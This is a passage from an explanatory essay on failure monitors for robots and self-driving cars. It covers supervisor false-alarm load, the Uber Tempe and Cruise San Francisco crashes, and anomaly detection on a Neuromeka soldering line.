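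An arm holding a load has a similar problem. If it freezes, it may keep holding a hot pan over someone's hand, and if the fallback cuts the power, it may drop the pan. Landeg and Tambe's system can also drop a load during its retreat, because it replays the gripper's commands in reverse and opens the gripper when the arm passes the point where it picked the load up. A dropped load does little harm in a simulator, but a real arm should probably put a full glass down before it retreats.

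A drone that loses its position estimate can't hover indefinitely either. In the second drone simulation, the drone couldn't stay inside its permitted area using only its remaining sensors, so it had to land.

### What false alarms cost a supervisor

Often the fallback is to call a person, who may be responsible for several robots. Suppose one person supervises 10 robots that each make 20 attempts an hour, and 5% of the 200 attempts fail. With the rates that Römer and colleagues measured on their real robot, the supervisor would get these alarms:

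| Monitor | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Average time between alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 6 | 25 | about 2 minutes |
| logpZO | 9 | 97 | about 34 seconds |

If each alarm takes a minute to check, VFD's alarms take up about half of the supervisor's time. logpZO's alarms need 106 minutes of checking for every hour of work, so the queue keeps growing, and a robot that needs help may wait behind dozens that do not. This wait uses up some of the time left to prevent harm. A supervisor who finds that four out of five alarms are false may also start to check them less carefully.

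Assigning fewer robots to each supervisor would shorten the queue but remove much of the benefit of automation. Alternatively, a robot could respond to a first alarm by slowing down or retrying, and call the supervisor only if the problem continues. After calling, it has to stay safe without help until the supervisor responds, so it needs a safe place to wait.

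## Do detectors catch the failures that occur in deployed robots?

Researchers staged most of the unfamiliar conditions in the tests so far. For example, they raised a camera by 10 centimetres, dimmed the lights, swapped a white towel for a green one or put a pan in the background. Staged changes are easy to repeat, and the researchers know which rollouts contain them. It is less clear whether a detector that does well on staged changes would also catch the failures of a deployed robot.

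### Staged changes and changes in use

Hodge and colleagues list many ways in which conditions change after deployment. Some resemble the changes tested in the laboratory, such as more rain or fog than the engineers planned for. Others come from the robot itself, such as when a camera starts to produce blurred images, a worn sensor mounting vibrates, or one program sends a temperature in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius. The robot's job can also change while the building stays the same. A cleaning robot in a hospital encounters different data from a delivery robot in the same corridors, and a robot that used to work with staff may start working with patients.

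These changes also happen at different speeds. The lights in a warehouse can fail in an instant, while the plants around a farm robot grow slowly. In most laboratory tests, the change is present from the first image or appears suddenly, so these tests provide little evidence about detecting slow drift. Benchmarks like LIBERO-Plus also change one aspect of a scene at a time, whereas a robot in use may face a worn gripper, a dirty lens and a new object all at once.

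As Hodge and colleagues point out, a detector's measured performance depends heavily on the OOD samples that the testers choose, and detectors still do worse on inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. Some dangerous cases differ only slightly from the training data, so a detector that flags a green towel may miss them. Ho and colleagues came closer to real use by testing their gauge-reading monitor partly at an industrial site, but they too defined the failures in advance.

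Records of real failures offer a different kind of evidence. They are few, but nobody designed them to suit a detector.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The accident report by the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes a timeline from the car's own records:

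| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
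| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time and kept tracking her until the crash. The classification was wrong throughout, but that alone need not have caused harm, because a car should avoid anything moving into its lane, whether a person, a bicycle or something unknown.

The harm came from how the next module used the classification. To predict a path, the system combined an object's recent positions with a typical goal for its class. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, for instance, usually follow the lane. But every time the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It then had no record that the woman was moving steadily across the road, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. According to the NTSB, the design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

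The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had been worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its software suppressed braking for the first second of an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software alerted the operator only when that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. At the same time, it planned a gentle slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether.

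The operator, the system's main fallback, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

### How early an alarm would have had to come

The software limited its braking to $a=7$ metres per second squared and let the deceleration build up by at most $j=5$ metres per second squared each second. From speed $v$, the car therefore needs a stopping distance of

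$$d=vT-\frac{jT^3}{6}+\frac{(v-jT^2/2)^2}{2a},\qquad T=\frac{a}{j}$$

where $T$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At the car's speed of about 20 metres per second, this gives about 42 metres, compared with 28 if the brakes could act at full force immediately. The car was 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before it got there. To stop completely within its own limits, it needed an alarm by then, a full second before the system recognised the emergency.

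A later alarm could still have made the crash less severe, but only with a different fallback. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under the same limits, it would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on $j$ to 20 and removed the one-second delay. With these changes, the same alarm would have reduced the speed at impact to roughly 23 mph. (These estimates ignore delays in the electronics and the brakes.)

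### Which monitors might have warned in Tempe

The investigation did not test the monitors from the earlier sections, so we can only infer from the timeline whether they would have raised that alarm.

A monitor that checked the car's operating conditions would probably have raised no alarm. The car was on an approved, mapped route that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times, it was within its speed limit, and the rules allowed driving at night. The system reported no sensor fault. An OOD detector that scored the whole camera image would probably not have flagged the street either. One that scored each object separately might have done better if the training data contained few people pushing bicycles across a road.

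The repeated changes of classification look like the most useful warning. Antonante and colleagues' consistency tests can compare successive moments, and a similar test could require that an object keep its class. This object had changed class several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, about half a second before the car had to start braking to stop in time. However, one cannot tell from a single crash how often the system also reclassified harmless objects, such as bushes or parked bicycles. If it did so constantly, an alarm based on these changes would have caused the unnecessary braking that Uber was trying to prevent.

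A monitor that compared the car's successive plans, as STAC does for robot arms, would probably have warned too late. The car had been slowing gently for a planned right turn and did not plan to steer around the woman until 1.5 seconds before impact.

A second model that judged the camera images would have had a similar problem. The woman becomes visible in the forward-camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, and even GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds to answer in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than in the video, so a person there could have seen more. The car's lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before impact, so a model with access to the lidar data would have had more time.

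The evidence for a simple independent system is firmer. The car came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 simulations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

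It was switched off because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on such a rule. The rest of a robot may therefore need changes before an independent monitor can be used.

Uber also fixed the prediction module itself, so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber replayed the crash data through its newer software, which classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The result is good, but Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes.

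### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her too, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

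Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed it using the published investigation, describes Exponent's part as an 86-page redacted document. The findings therefore come from an investigation that Cruise paid for, and parts of the evidence are not public.

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. It then misclassified its collision with her as a side impact and pulled over in response. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three technical errors. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, and it misjudged both which part of the taxi had hit her and its own position.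 The first error presumably concerns her position after the impact, since the taxi had tracked her correctly until then.

In this case the fallback caused further harm. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. A monitor that only detects that something is wrong could not have identified which response was safe.

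Again, any judgement about other monitors is inference. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, and its sensors detected the first collision only moments before the second. An OOD detector might well have flagged a person flying through the air, but probably too late to prevent the impact. An alarm would have been more useful after the impact, when the taxi could no longer detect a pedestrian it had been tracking right in front of it. A check that people do not vanish could have flagged this, and the taxi could have treated her position as unknown and stayed where it was.

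A slow second model could also have helped at this point. A car that has just hit something can usually wait several seconds while a vision-language model checks the last images for signs that someone is underneath. However, someone would still have had to foresee that the car would need this check before moving.

In both crashes, the sensors detected the person before the impact, and the serious errors came in later stages of the pipeline. A monitor that only checked the camera images for unfamiliar content would not have checked those stages. But two crashes are too few to show how often this happens. Both cars also had modular systems, and investigators could not have found the wrong classification so easily in the records of an end-to-end policy.

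### A soldering robot on a production line

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging account in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. They work for the robot maker Neuromeka and put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor line in the company's own factory. The robot picks up a motor core, pushes three cables into holes with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, and solders them. Learned controllers handle the grasping, the insertion and the approach of the soldering iron. A conventional program sets the order of the steps and plays back fixed motions for the rest.

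In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot made 108 motors, which took 324 insertions and solder joints. Two of the 324 failed, for a success rate of 99.4%. Human workers found both failures during routine quality checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

Both failures began with a monitor error. The insertion policy also predicts the probability that the cable is fully inserted, and the program moves on once this probability is high enough. In both cases, the cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent, and then snapped in with a jolt. While vibrating, it was briefly fully inserted, so the monitor reported success, but the cable then settled partway out. One correct reading was not enough to establish that the task was complete. An OOD detector might have flagged the bent cable or the vibration, but probably not the final image, which looked like a success.

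As a remedy, Kim and colleagues required the success signal to last for half a second. A short wait does almost no harm here, unlike with emergency alarms, where a one-second wait used up most of the remaining time in Tempe.

The robot had also failed on unfamiliar inputs, but during development. Early versions could not guide the cable or the soldering iron to the hole when a motor was in a position missing from the training data. Kim and colleagues mostly fixed such failures by collecting corrective demonstrations, 5 for insertion and 14 for soldering. For a robot with a narrow task, an unfamiliar input that causes failure can therefore be a reason to collect a little more data rather than add a permanent alarm.

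### Detection rates for eight anomalies

After the production run, Kim and colleagues added monitors for eight types of anomaly. The occurrence rates in the table come from that run, but the detection rates come from later stress tests in which the researchers deliberately caused each anomaly.

| Anomaly | How the robot detects it | Occurrence in production | Detection in stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
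| Wrong motor size | Size of the motor's outline | 0% | 100% |
| Foreign object or badly placed motor | Vision-language model | 0% | 98.3% |
| Missing or wrong cable | Distance to features of normal images | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Faulty lighting or blocked camera | Average brightness | 0% | 100% |
| Insertion ends too early | Success signal must last 0.5 seconds | 0.6% | 100% |
| Insertion fails | Time limit | 0.9% | 100% |
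| Soldering fails | Learned classifier | 0% | 78% |
| Solder feeder fails | Signal from the feeder | 0.3% | 100% |

Only the time limit and a force sensor were already in use during the run, so the table does not show how many real failures the full set of monitors would have caught. The force sensor detects stuck cables, which the cameras cannot reliably distinguish from inserted ones.

Each detection rate comes from 60 trials, some with the anomaly and some without, and 98.3% is 59 out of 60. The rates therefore apparently count correct decisions across all trials, which mixes missed anomalies with false alarms. For missing cables, 96.7% means two errors. If half of the trials were normal and both errors were false alarms, a check before each of the 324 insertions would stop the robot needlessly about 22 times in the five-hour run, which had two real cases of missing cables. If both errors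 were missed anomalies, there might be no needless stops.

Even catching 30 anomalies out of 30 shows only that a detector's true detection rate is above about 90%.

Kim and colleagues' weakest monitor checks the solder joints by reusing the insertion monitor. After soldering, the robot releases a clamp, and a cable without solder should fall back into its hole. If the monitor then detects a fully inserted cable, the joint has failed. This check worked in only 78% of trials, so workers still inspect finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, in which time the robot makes about five more. The inspections also matter for anomalies that nobody listed in advance.

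Most of these monitors are very simple, and each checks one thing at the stage where it can go wrong. The cable check is a nearest-neighbour OOD detector, but it only has to recognise one small scene under controlled lighting. The vision-language model runs while the robot is waiting to unload a motor, so its slowness does not delay production. Foreign objects were mostly harmless because the grasping controller ignores anything that does not look like a motor, though a general OOD detector might have stopped the line for them.

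A separate monitor for people near the robot did run throughout production. It uses a laser scanner and a neural network to find obstacles, slows the robot when something comes near the table, and stops it when something enters the work area. When Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from 10 motors, the monitor added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a simpler rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 centimetres of the table. They describe the monitor as a research prototype, and it has no safety certification.

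### What safety reviewers ask of a detector

Before a factory relies on such monitors, it needs to know how good they have to be. Hodge and colleagues ask developers to state this as a number before they build anything. A maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate can be tested, whereas a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is useless because no test can prove that a system meets it.

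A detector's required performance should depend on the harm that the whole robot could cause. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. For a safety-critical robot, they consider a low rate of missed detections more important than a high area under the curve. They also take false alarms seriously, since these can slow the system down and make operators distrust it. Uber's one-second delay was meant to deal with false alarms, but it also made correct alarms much less useful.

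A detector also has to finish its check in time. Complex detectors can overload the robot's computer, so developers should guarantee a check's worst-case running time, not just its average. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report running times and even fewer that consider the worst case. In the Tempe crash, about 3.4 seconds passed between the first detection of the woman and the last moment when the car could have come to a full stop within the software's limits. A monitor that usually took half a second but occasionally took four could have met a target for average running time and still responded too late.

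They also want monitors at several levels, including the sensor data, the model's outputs and the assumptions in the safety case. The Tempe crash illustrates the problem with assumptions, because Uber's system had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although people do this on ordinary roads. Hodge and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for this kind of mismatch between what a system should do and what its specification requires. A monitor built from the same specification could easily have the same gap.

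Finally, developers need a plan for what to do after an alarm, beyond the robot's immediate fallback. They might have to retrain the policy or the detector, or revise the safety case. Hodge and colleagues also suggest using the frequency and accuracy of OOD detections to decide whether a system is ready for release.

### The record that would answer the question

Crash reports cannot provide a detection rate, because investigators write them only after something has gone wrong. If a monitor prevented nine crashes and missed the tenth, only the tenth would lead to a report. A company's account may have the opposite bias, describing the failures that its new monitor catches and leaving out the false alarms.

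The figures on Uber's test cars are incomplete. Uber gave investigators a list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber also told investigators that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms. But NTSB gives no alarm counts for either version of the software, and the new version drove at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is much easier than the road in Tempe.

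A useful record would count all attempts or hours of operation, including the uneventful ones. For each alarm, it would give the time, the monitor that raised it, the robot's response and the outcome. It would also need an independent search for failures that raised no alarm, like the quality checks on the soldering line. Finally, it would have to list changes to the policy, monitor or threshold, because results from one version may not apply to the next.

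If the monitor stops the robot after an alarm, nobody sees whether the robot would have failed. An operator could first let the monitor record alarms without acting on them, as Liu and colleagues did with ReAP. This is reasonable for a cable that a worker can repair in 47 seconds, but not for a car approaching a pedestrian. For dangerous failures, the operator would have to replay the recorded data in a simulator, as Uber did, and accept the simulator's errors.

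For the soldering robot, such a record would not take long to collect. The robot failed twice in 324 operations. At that rate, collecting the 29 failures needed to confirm a detection rate above 90% would take about 4,700 operations, or roughly 75 hours of production. The same data could be used to measure how often the monitors stop the line for no reason, which the stress tests do not measure.
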